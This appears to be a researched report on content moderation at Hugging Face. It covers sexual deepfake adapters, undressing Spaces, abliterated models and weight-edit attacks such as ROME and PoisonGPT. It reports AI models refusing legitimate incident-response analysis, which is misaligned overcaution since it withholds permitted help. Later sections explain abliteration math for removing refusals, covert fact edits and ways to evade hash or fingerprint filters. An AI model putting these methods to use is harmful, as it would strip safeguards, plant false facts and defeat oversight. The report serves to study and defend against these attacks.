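The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If a model page displayed a fake nude of a real person as a sample, that person could use the law to have the picture removed. The law probably doesn't cover the adapter that made the picture, because a file of weights doesn't depict anyone.

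The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone had used the tool to produce an image. The offence wouldn't cover a general image model just because people could misuse it, since the tool must be made or adapted to generate such images.

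### What is unsettled about storing weights?

Hugging Face's terms make users "solely responsible" for what they post, according to ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for Posted Content*, but a contract with an uploader doesn't cancel the hub's duties to regulators or victims under these laws. It is also fairly clear that a host must act when it receives convincing evidence that a file is illegal.

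The main dispute about the EU ban is whether weights alone count as an "AI system". The AI Act's scope distinguishes systems from models (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the ban refers to systems. A file of weights does nothing until other software runs it, and an adapter also needs its parent model.

*EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), written for a Swedish digital rights foundation, describes it as uncertain whether the ban covers distributing weights alone. It then treats someone who makes an adapter for undressing people as the provider of a prohibited system, and considers it illegal to share the adapter on a platform available in the EU. These two positions are hard to reconcile. The second fits the law's purpose better, since a developer could otherwise avoid the ban by leaving out a few lines of ordinary loading code, but the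 first fits the wording better. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle the question.

Even on the stricter reading, the uploader is more likely than the hub to be the provider, and the hub only stores the file. The Digital Services Act could still require the hub to remove the file after a report, because an adapter that is illegal to share would count as illegal content. Alexandersson expects this to have some effect on hubs but doesn't predict how many models they will remove. He also warns that fear of large fines could lead companies to block lawful material.

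Hugging Face's position is weaker for Spaces, which are small apps that let visitors run models in a browser, often on the company's own computers. A Space combines weights with an interface and the code to run them, so it looks much more like a complete system, and Hugging Face can hardly argue that it is only storing a file. The person who built the Space may still be the provider.

Most of these duties begin when somebody notices and reports a problem. A sexual image on a model page can prompt a complaint within hours, but a wrong dose from Heron-Clinic might look like an ordinary mistake. Even a doctor who caught it would have little reason to suspect that someone had edited the weights.

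## How have the rules been applied to sexual deepfake and uncensored models?

Hugging Face's rules leave a lot to its staff's judgement, and outsiders have several times found the company removing one model while leaving a similar one online. In an early example, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported in late 2023 that the company had taken down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, including one called "XiJinPing_Singing". A co-founder of Hugging Face who removed one of them said that the terms of the model's underlying software forbade "political purposes" and that Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonating someone without consent.

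Both reasons would apply equally to an American president, but models that did much the same with Joe Biden's voice were still online. A few weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site, and 404 Media asked whether the company was giving Xi special treatment. That's possible, but it may also be that somebody complained about the Xi models and nobody complained about the Biden ones. Staff who rely on reports can apply the same rule to every complaint and still treat similar models differently.

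### Adapters of named people

Many sexual deepfake models are LoRA adapters trained on photographs of one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) analysed metadata from Civitai and Hugging Face and found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. That count isn't limited to sexual models. Users had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

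In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute expected Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people to remove all the models it studied from that site. Hugging Face imposed no such general ban and dealt with files individually, often after journalists had pointed them out.

404 Media reported that Hugging Face hosted thousands of models of real people. More than a week later, in July 2025, the models were still up, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. One of them, online for almost five months, was for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Dozens of others had explicit file names, and most of the adapters that Transformer examined were for use with image models made for pornography, which made them hard to present as tools for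 ordinary portraits.

Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model in its article. A spokesperson replied that the team was "always working on identifying" content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report examples through the site or by email. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some of the models, but others remained, including a video model of the same actress. It also hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders, whose accounts still held many similar models that weren't on Transformer's list. Staff seem to have checked the links they received without looking much further into the uploaders' accounts.

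A year later, some of this material was gone, including the adapter of the teenage-looking actress. Most of the uploaders still had accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. But Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, found another user with more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. None of the adapters had an age restriction, and the file names showed they were for use with a pornographic image model. Transformer sent Hugging Face all the links and received no comment before publication.

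### What did the AI Forensics audit find?

Somebody has to make an adapter for each person in advance, but an image-editing model needs only one photograph, so people can use it against a classmate or a colleague as easily as against a celebrity. Many of these models run in Spaces, Hugging Face's browser apps. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined such apps for AI Forensics in three studies in the summer of 2026. They objected to intimate images of real people made without consent, not to AI-generated pornography in general.

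On 25 June, the first study collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. It then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent checked the finished picture, usually with the explicit-image detector that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's request or the uploaded photograph. A later letter from a US senator put the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500, so about 15 had any check.

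Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code. The method also can't detect safeguards outside the Space's own code. For example, a developer may have trained the underlying model to refuse such requests, or the Space may pass them to an outside service with its own filter.

The second study addressed part of this problem by testing the models themselves. The researchers gave each of the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied, without any attempt to get around refusals. Nine models and a single request are too few to estimate how many image editors on the hub would do the same. But because the tools were prominent and the request was simple, it's fair to conclude that a user needed neither technical skill nor an obscure model.

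For the third study, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded users' requests for one week. They didn't advertise the Spaces for adult content. The Spaces never produced a picture and gave every user a generic error message. The researchers stored the requests and the pictures users uploaded, but no account names or IP addresses.

The researchers collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages, classified them with Google's Gemma 4 model and checked a subset by hand. About 790 submissions, or 73 per cent, were sexual. Of these, 83 per cent asked the app to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 per cent, targeted a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of requests featured recognisable individuals, so a policy that protected only celebrities would have missed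 nearly everyone in these pictures.

The 73 per cent is a share of submissions, not people. Someone who received an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each new version would count. The researchers deliberately didn't record accounts, so the number of users is unknown. It's also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

Bouchaud and Semenzin describe their 73 per cent share of sexual submissions as a lower bound because their Spaces had no adult branding. That is a good reason to expect a higher share on Spaces with adult branding. The figure is less convincing as a lower bound for ordinary image editors, because repeated attempts may have raised it and an unknown app may attract people whose requests better-known tools have refused. Even if retries had tripled the number of sexual submissions and left the others unchanged,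 the true share would still be about 47 per cent.

The audit also found posts on Hugging Face in which users scored undressing services on how well they preserved the person's face and listed their prices. These posts were ordinary text that the company could have found with a keyword search, so the difficulty of moderating models doesn't explain why they were there.

### Could Hugging Face filter every Space?

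AI Forensics notified Hugging Face of its findings before publishing them on 28 July 2026. The company reportedly told the magazine WIRED that it wasn't technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. It acknowledged a "gap" in how many developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on the problem.

The technical argument has some merit because a Space can contain almost any program. One may take a photograph and a sentence as input, another may take a video and slider settings, and a third may send everything to an external server. A filter designed for the first may be useless for the other two.

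*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026), a paper on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), argued that most popular Spaces are much more alike than this suggests. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces at the top of the trending list, 83 per cent used Gradio, Hugging Face's free framework for building AI demos. Gradio normally gives an app a standard interface that other programs can use, so a tester can automatically send the same picture and request to dozens of Spaces.

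The researchers built a prototype that does this. It checks whether the output is sexual and whether it still shows the person in the original photograph, because flagging every nude picture would also catch sexual images that adults make legally and with consent. Free software already exists for detecting nudity and comparing faces. The prototype found several Spaces that could digitally undress any person, so such Spaces were still available after the audit.

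Bouchaud and Faddoul didn't publish an error rate, and describe several weaknesses. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as the same person. A nudity detector can miss sexualised pictures of people who are still dressed, which some users in the live study requested. The method also doesn't cover tools that generate a celebrity's face without an uploaded photograph, and about one in six trending Spaces didn't use Gradio.

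The prototype tests what an app can do, and a hub can run such tests even where it can't practically inspect live traffic. The prototype therefore doesn't quite contradict Hugging Face's reply, which was about filtering every user's requests and outputs. Hugging Face could, for instance, test popular image editors and require the owners of those that fail to add a filter. Removing every editor that fails would be a much blunter response. It would affect most of the leading image editors, if the seven models out of nine are representative, and more than a quarter of the requests in the live study were for mundane jobs such as removing a background.

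Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make non-consensual intimate images, and how many it had removed. She also asked how people could notify the company that someone had used a hosted tool to make such images of them.

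Hassan also asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter requests or outputs, and which technical limits had stopped it. This is probably the most useful question in the letter, because an account of a failed attempt would be much better evidence than a general statement that filtering is impossible, and might show that the obstacle applies only to unusual Spaces. The letter set a deadline of 20 August but was only a request for information. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published a reply or announced a check that covers all Spaces.

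### The dispute over uncensored models

People disagree about whether uncensored language models break the rules, because a model without refusals isn't necessarily made for the attacks that the rules prohibit. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", and many were still there in November.

The company has taken down at least one uncensored model, a derivative of GLM-5.3, which is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It did so in early October. Stokel-Walker wrote in Transformer that the uploader, Audnai, had marketed the derivative as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Audnai kept a second abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and Audnai said the model refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

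Other accounts offered models for the same purpose as the one Hugging Face had removed. The page of another GLM-5.3 derivative described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said they had tested it by producing working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). That seems at least as close to breaking the rule on malicious code as anything in the deleted model's name. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

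Critics of these models worry about how capable the originals have become. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards. A 12 per cent success rate is more worrying than it may sound, because an attacker can try repeatedly at little cost, though the model may fail every time on some flaws. The flaws were already known, so people who keep their browsers up to date may be protected against many of them.

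George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, argued at a conference that open models were now almost as good as the best closed ones, and that anyone could use them without guardrails, whatever their intentions. CrowdStrike and Anthropic both have a commercial interest here, since CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, made a narrower point that doesn't depend on how good the models are. Woodward accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Once one person uploads such a model, others can use it without doing that work, including people who could never have done it themselves.

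On the other side, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a free tool that edits out a model's refusals, calls those refusals "censorship" and says removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". According to Stokel-Walker, people who provide such tools point out that an abliterated model won't necessarily be used for harm. Deleting abliterated models from a hub also won't prevent people from making new ones as long as anyone can download Heretic and an ordinary open-weight model.

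Defenders can also point to Hugging Face's own experience. While investigating the July 2026 break-in, its team asked leading AI models to analyse the attacker's commands. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* explains that the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish the investigators from attackers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company ended up using a Chinese model. A company that hosts open models has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the problem it describes is plausible, since investigators have little time to work around refusals during an attack. The episode is weaker evidence that defenders need abliterated models, because Hugging Face got around the refusals by switching to another developer's model.

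Much of the disagreement depends on how many would-be attackers can run a capable model but can't, or won't bother to, edit one, and there is little public evidence on this. For the largest models the number may be fairly small, because anyone with the expensive hardware and expertise to run them could probably use Heretic too. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, so a ready-made copy helps many more people, but these models are less useful for a serious attack. The critics' case is therefore strongest for models between these extremes, which are good enough to do damage and easy enough to run at home. More models will fit that description as small models improve.

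Andy Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues provided the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the question. It is easier to judge particular uploads than all 6,500 together. A general model without refusals has plenty of lawful uses, and its uploader may have had no harmful purpose. Even "offensive security" is a legitimate profession, in which companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. But someone who advertises a model's ability to write working ransomware has a much weaker case for calling it a neutral tool.

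### What leads Hugging Face to remove a model?

Audnai uploaded two models derived from GLM-5.3, both with their refusals removed, but only the one whose name advertised attacks disappeared. The comparison is rough, but it fits the policy's ban on content "designed" for attacks. Moderators can't tell from the weights what a model was designed for, so they have to rely heavily on its name and description.

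But a plainly worded name often isn't enough to get a model removed. The derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" was still online in November, and adapters with explicit file names stayed up for months. Somebody usually has to alert Hugging Face, and sending an exact link seems to work better than general publicity. In July 2025, the models that Transformer checked were still online after more than a week of public criticism, but the company deleted some of them soon after receiving links to them.

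A model's capabilities seem to matter least in decisions to remove it. None of the removals described here appears to have followed a test of what the model could do. Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 stayed online although it was described on its page as complying with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests.

These cases probably make Hugging Face look more passive than it is. Journalists look for harmful models that are still available, while a model that staff remove within an hour may leave no public trace. The company doesn't appear to publish figures that would show how often this happens. It also hasn't explained the GLM-5.3 removal, so a complaint from Z.ai or a security company could have mattered more than the model's name.

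Judging models by their descriptions takes little effort and spares general models that have many harmless uses, but it works mainly against uploaders who are candid about what they offer. Someone whose model "for offensive cyber" is removed can publish a similar one as "unrestricted" and not mention attacks. In November, Audnai still had several models on the site under labels of that kind, and had updated one of them only days before Stokel-Walker's article appeared.

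## Do warnings and removals reach copies and descendants?

When Hugging Face removes a model, it takes one repository offline. Anyone who has already downloaded the files still has them, as Cornelißen warned after the company disabled the malicious GGUF models of November 2026. The hub can't easily alert these people, because anyone can download from an ordinary public repository without an account.

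Copies in other repositories also stay online. Suppose Hugging Face removes Heron-Clinic-Free, the medical model that a hobbyist edited to stop it from refusing requests. A third person's GGUF conversion would stay up in its own repository, and so would a fourth account's re-upload of that conversion under another name. A merge of the hobbyist's weights with another model's would stay up too. To remove them, staff would have to find each one, and the model cards may not mention Heron-Clinic-Free.

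Copies can also remain online when developers delete their own models. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*.

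### The Civitai archive

Some users make copies to get around a removal. When Civitai announced its ban on models of real people in May 2025, it gave the original uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. Other users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save the models, and they uploaded the files to Hugging Face. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these copies. The Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, for transferring models in batches.

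The uploaders gave the repositories bland names that didn't identify the person depicted. To find a particular model, users went to a separate website, where the archivists had linked each deleted Civitai model to its copies and added sample images. This arrangement made the models hard to moderate by name or description. It was also hard for the people depicted to report them, since a woman who searched Hugging Face for her name would find nothing.

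404 Media traced the copies with help from Wagner and Cetinić, two researchers at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (2026), analysed more than 230,000 Civitai models and 40 million user-made images. The researchers gave 404 Media a spreadsheet with the name, old address and SHA-256 hash (a file fingerprint) of each deleted model. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies on Hugging Face amounted to roughly a tenth of them, or more if 404 Media missed some.

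Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the copies. It deleted some models after journalists sent links, but left the main uploaders' accounts open. Transformer found that a few users seemed to have uploaded much of the material, and one of them mentioned the archive project in their profile. Staff could therefore have found many more copies by checking those accounts or the archivists' website. It is unclear how many of the 5,000 are still online.

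### Copies on other sites

After one hub removes a model, another may still offer it. On 29 November 2026, when all five malicious GGUF models were offline at Hugging Face, Ollama still offered a copy of one from an account with the same name, timdedid. The page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen found that the SHA-256 hash Ollama listed for the file matched the one in Düzgün's published analysis. Nobody had altered the file, so Ollama could have found it by searching for that hash.

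Other projects try to keep models available whatever the hubs decide. Pirate Face (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*) offers Hugging Face models as torrents, which people download from one another's computers as well as from the hub. It lists more than 669,000 eligible models and says it accepts those with Apache-2.0 or MIT licences. If Hugging Face removed a model, the hub would no longer be a source, and the torrent would work only while someone with the complete files was online. The trending models on the site's home page had fewer than ten sources each. Obscure models could therefore disappear quite quickly after a removal, though popular ones may well survive.

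Copies of gated models can lose their gates in much the same way. Someone who accepts the conditions can upload the weights to a new repository without a gate, where the next user never sees the conditions. Some licences allow people to pass on the weights, so these copies aren't always illegal. The forum advice to look for an ungated copy of Llama suggests that they exist, but it is unclear how common they are. According to AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas*, Noema Atlas, a program for sharing models directly between computers, shares public models by default but keeps gated ones private until the user agrees to share them. This prevents accidental sharing but leaves the decision to the downloader rather than the developer who set up the gate.

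### How far do flagged models spread?

A warning label has even less reach than a removal, because it stays on the model's page while other people's software downloads the model by name. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how widely people use models with such warnings. They began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. The warnings concerned code that could run when a user loaded or ran the model, and hidden changes to its architecture.

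The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name and recorded any software packages from the matching projects. They also looked for Spaces whose code mentioned the models. They identified descendants using the parent models that uploaders had declared.

| Place | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
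| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Declared children | 136 (0.8%) | 419 child models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and it had 24 declared children. Only four of those children had switched to Safetensors, and most had no scan result.

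The totals are better evidence of exposure than of danger. Protect AI flags any ability to run code, and the flagged model with the most children was YOLO11, published by its developer, Ultralytics. Harmless files from the YOLO family often trigger false alarms. The model that appeared most often on GitHub was a tiny one from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automated software tests. Finding a model's name in a program's code also doesn't prove that anyone runs that part of the program. But the 419 children are probably an undercount, because the search missed undeclared derivatives.

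A fine-tune doesn't necessarily inherit a dangerous file. Even if someone starts from a malicious pickle file, the training software normally saves the result in a new file without the old loading instructions. Of the 419 children, 43 also had warnings, though some of these may have had problems they didn't inherit. A harmful change to the weights is more likely to carry over, because the fine-tune starts from those weights.

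Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 of the GitHub repositories to see how developers load flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the file's hash or origin. Of the 554 places where code loaded a model in a way relevant to its warning, they counted 553 as unprotected.

That last figure may overstate the problem. In 261 cases, the code had turned off a safety setting or left it out. One of these settings is `weights_only`, PyTorch's protection against malicious pickle files. Recent versions of PyTorch turn it on by default, so leaving it out is safe for users who have updated.

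The researchers suggest that download software should warn users, or ask for approval, when a program requests a flagged model. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, already does something similar for ordinary software by alerting developers when a package they use has a known flaw. Hugging Face could also use its model tree to put a notice on the page of each declared child. This sample has only 419 children, so people could review each case before the notice appeared, which would avoid spreading a false alarm from a parent to all its descendants.

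### Matching identical files

A hub could block re-uploads of a removed model by keeping the SHA-256 hash of each weight file it removes and checking the hash of every new upload against that list. The chance of two different files sharing a hash is negligible, and the comparison takes almost no computing power. Hugging Face already looks up file hashes at VirusTotal, and Civitai uses hashes to identify the models on its site.

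However, any change to the file produces a different hash. Someone could change the last decimal place of a single weight in Heron-Clinic-Free, or edit the text in the file's header without changing the weights. Converting the model to GGUF also changes the hash, even if the person converting it isn't trying to hide anything.

Hashing each tensor separately would help a little. Heron-8B would have a few hundred tensors, and changing one weight would change only one hash. The hub could also ignore changes to the header. But quantization changes most of the stored numbers, so very few hashes would still match.

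Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, may already provide some of the information needed to trace copies of a removed model. *backups*, an organisation on the hub, stores copies of other developers' models. On its page, its members ask Hugging Face not to delete the copies, arguing that they shouldn't take up additional space because the organisation uses Xet. If they are right, the hub can already detect when an upload contains data it has stored before. Hugging Face could use this to flag copies of a removed model, provided that it kept a record of the original's data.

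A simple hash list might catch many re-uploads, because people who archive models usually want to prove that their copies are genuine. Pirate Face displays Hugging Face's SHA-256 hash for each file so that downloaders can check for tampering. The Civitai archive's website lets users search by a model's original hash. Altering the files to avoid a filter would make these checks useless. A hash list would work much less well against someone who only wants to keep a harmful model online and doesn't care whether the copy is exact.

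### Matching altered copies

To find altered copies, a hub could measure how similar two sets of weights are. One common measure is cosine similarity. For two models with the same architecture, let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the weights at matching positions:

similarity = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The similarity is 1 if the two sets of weights are identical, and usually close to 0 if developers trained the models separately from different random starting points. A quantized copy still scores highly. If rounding adds random errors about a tenth as large as the weights, the copy's similarity to the original is about 1/√1.01, or 0.995.

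The hub would need to keep some of the removed model's weights as a fingerprint, because this calculation can't be done with a hash. It could, for example, save 10,000 weights from fixed positions in the large matrices. At two bytes each, they would take up 20 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for all of Heron-8B, and fingerprints for 100,000 removed models would fit in 2 gigabytes. With 10,000 weights, unrelated models would typically score within about 0.02 of zero, so a score of 0.995 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

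A removed model's harmless relatives would also match. The hobbyist changed Heron-Clinic only slightly to make Heron-Clinic-Free, so a filter for Heron-Clinic-Free would probably catch Heron-Clinic too. To distinguish the two, the hub could subtract Heron-Clinic's weights from those of both the removed model and the new upload, then compare the differences. The hub would need to know the right parent and keep its weights. Quantization makes the comparison harder, because the rounding errors can be larger than the edit.

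An uploader who knows how the filter works can also change the stored numbers without changing the model's behaviour. A LoRA adapter's effect depends only on the product of its two matrices, *B* and *A*. If *B* has 16 columns, the uploader can choose any invertible 16-by-16 matrix *R* and store *BR* and *R*⁻¹*A* instead. Their product is still *BA*, so the adapter has the same effect, though every stored number may be different. The hub could detect such copies by comparing the products.

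In a full model, the uploader can reorder the units inside a layer and rearrange the connected weights to match. This changes the weights at the fingerprint's positions but not the model's answers, apart from tiny rounding differences. To recognise such a copy, the hub would need a fingerprint that doesn't depend on the order of the units. Neither hashes nor weight fingerprints would reliably find a new adapter trained from scratch on photographs of the same actress, although people could use it for the same purpose as the one the hub removed.

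### Shared lists of removed models

It is unclear whether any hub uses hashes or weight fingerprints to block re-uploads of models it has removed, or shares lists of them with other hubs. Hugging Face's VirusTotal lookup can recognise known malware, but an adapter that reproduces someone's face may contain no malicious code to detect. If Ollama checks uploads against hashes from elsewhere, that check had not removed the timdedid file by 29 November.

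Hubs that shared a list would also need to record why each model was on it, because their rules differ. 404 Media found banned Civitai models on Hugging Face, including two of Vladimir Putin, which people might use for satire. Hugging Face has no general ban on models of real people, so it might reasonably keep them.

The hubs would probably have to keep the list private as well. 404 Media found the banned models by entering Wagner and Cetinić's data into the archivists' website, and anyone else with the same list could have downloaded them that way.

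## What do file scanners miss when the weights themselves are edited?

A file scanner looks for dangerous code, and a weight edit adds none. Suppose someone alters Heron-Clinic so that it gives the wrong dose for one drug, then saves it as a Safetensors file. The tensors in the new file have the same names, shapes and sizes as those in the old one, and only some of their values differ. A weight of 0.0132 might now be 0.0127, and the loader accepts either, because any number that fits the format is a valid weight.

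The edit would also pass a scan in a pickle file, because it changes only the stored numbers, not the loading instructions. A denylist of dangerous values wouldn't work either, because no single weight stands for a drug or a dose, and 0.0127 probably occurs many times in harmless models.

A hash mismatch shows that a file differs from its parent, but every honest fine-tune, merge and conversion also produces one. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a matching hash only confirms that a download is the file someone listed. An attacker who publishes an edited model can publish its correct hash beside it.

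### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known method for changing a single fact, to study where language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then added noise to the subject's name, so that the model often failed to give the right answer, and restored the original states one at a time to see which ones corrected it. Across 1,000 facts, restoring the states of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the point where the model processed the last piece of the subject's name.

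ROME therefore edits one matrix in one of those layers. It treats the matrix as a lookup table, in which a key (a list of numbers that represents the subject) returns a value (a list that represents what the model knows about it). The edit makes one key return a new value:

*W′* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The table gives the sizes for Heron-8B if the matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix.

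| Symbol | Meaning | Size in Heron-8B |
|---|---|---|
| *W*, *W′* | The matrix before and after the edit | 4,096 × 14,336 |
| *k* | The key for the subject, such as a drug's name | 14,336 numbers |
| *v* | The new value, which leads the model to the new answer | 4,096 numbers |
| *C* | A summary of the keys that ordinary text produces | 14,336 × 14,336 |
| *Λ* | The gap between the new value and the old one, scaled to fit | 4,096 numbers |

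Multiplying the edited matrix by *k* shows why this works. The result is *Wk* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*. The factor (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* cancels the divisor in *Λ*, which leaves *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*.

For any other key *q*, the output changes by *Λ* times the number (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q*. If *q* has little in common with *k*, that number is close to zero and the output hardly changes. The matrix *C* reduces the change for patterns that are common in ordinary text.

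For example, suppose there are two keys and *C* is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The key (1, 0) returns (2, 0), and the key (0, 1) returns (0, 3). To make the first key return (0, 2), the edit adds a matrix whose first column is (−2, 2) and whose second column is zero. The second key still returns (0, 3). In a real model keys overlap, so an edit can also change related facts.

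In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 99.8 per cent of the time after editing with ROME, compared with 22.2 per cent before. ROME changes one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris won't necessarily mention it when someone asks for landmarks in Paris.

The change is called "rank-one" because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. In Heron-8B it can alter all 58.7 million weights in the matrix, or 0.7 per cent of the model. But the column has 4,096 numbers and the row has 14,336, so 18,432 numbers describe the whole edit. At two bytes each, they take up about 37 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

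*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) considers attackers who want a false fact to carry over into multi-step reasoning while unrelated answers stay correct. In Heron-Clinic, a wrong dose per kilogram could lead to a wrong daily total for every patient.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security used ROME to show how such a model could reach the public. Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* describes how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h".

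The two then ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1 per cent. They argued that a hub which tested models before accepting them would have passed both. The conclusion is reasonable, but ToxiGen was an easy test to pass because a false belief about the moon landing has little to do with toxic language. A history quiz might have caught the edit if it included a question about the landing.

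The demonstration had little practical effect. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times, and Huynh thought most of them knew about the edit. A notice on the page said that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but didn't mention the false fact. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't told it about the planned upload.

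Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly explained what it had done. A spokesperson told Vice that the model broke the rule against intentionally deceptive content. She also called Mithril's framing an advertisement, since the company was promoting its own product for proving a model's origin. But she agreed that existing ways of examining models could miss important behaviour. The case shows that the hub would act against a covert edit once it knew of one, but Hugging Face didn't have to find this edit because Mithril announced it.

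### Removing refusals

Abliteration changes a model's general behavior rather than a single fact. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Each layer in these models reads from and adds to a running list of numbers, which in Heron-8B would have 4,096 entries. The researchers averaged this list over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gave what they called the refusal direction.

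Adding this direction to a model's internal states made the model refuse even harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction led the models to answer many requests they previously refused.

The weight edit makes that erasure permanent. Let *r* be the refusal direction, scaled to a length of one. Every matrix *W* that adds to the running list becomes:

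*W′* = *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*

The term *r*ᵀ*W* measures how far each column of the matrix pushes the output along *r*, and the edit subtracts that amount. This gives *r*ᵀ*W′* = *r*ᵀ*W* − (*r*ᵀ*r*)*r*ᵀ*W*, which is zero because *r* has a length of one and so *r*ᵀ*r* is 1. The edited matrix's output therefore has no component along *r* for any input. If *r* pointed along the first of the 4,096 entries, the edit would set the first row of each matrix to zero and leave the other rows unchanged.

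This edit changes far more weights than ROME does, because it modifies the embedding matrix and two matrices in every layer. If Heron-8B had 32 layers, the matrices in those layers alone would contain about 2.4 billion of the changed weights, or 30 per cent of the model. Yet anyone with the original model could reproduce the edit from the 4,096 numbers in *r*. The number of weights an edit changes is therefore a poor guide to its complexity.

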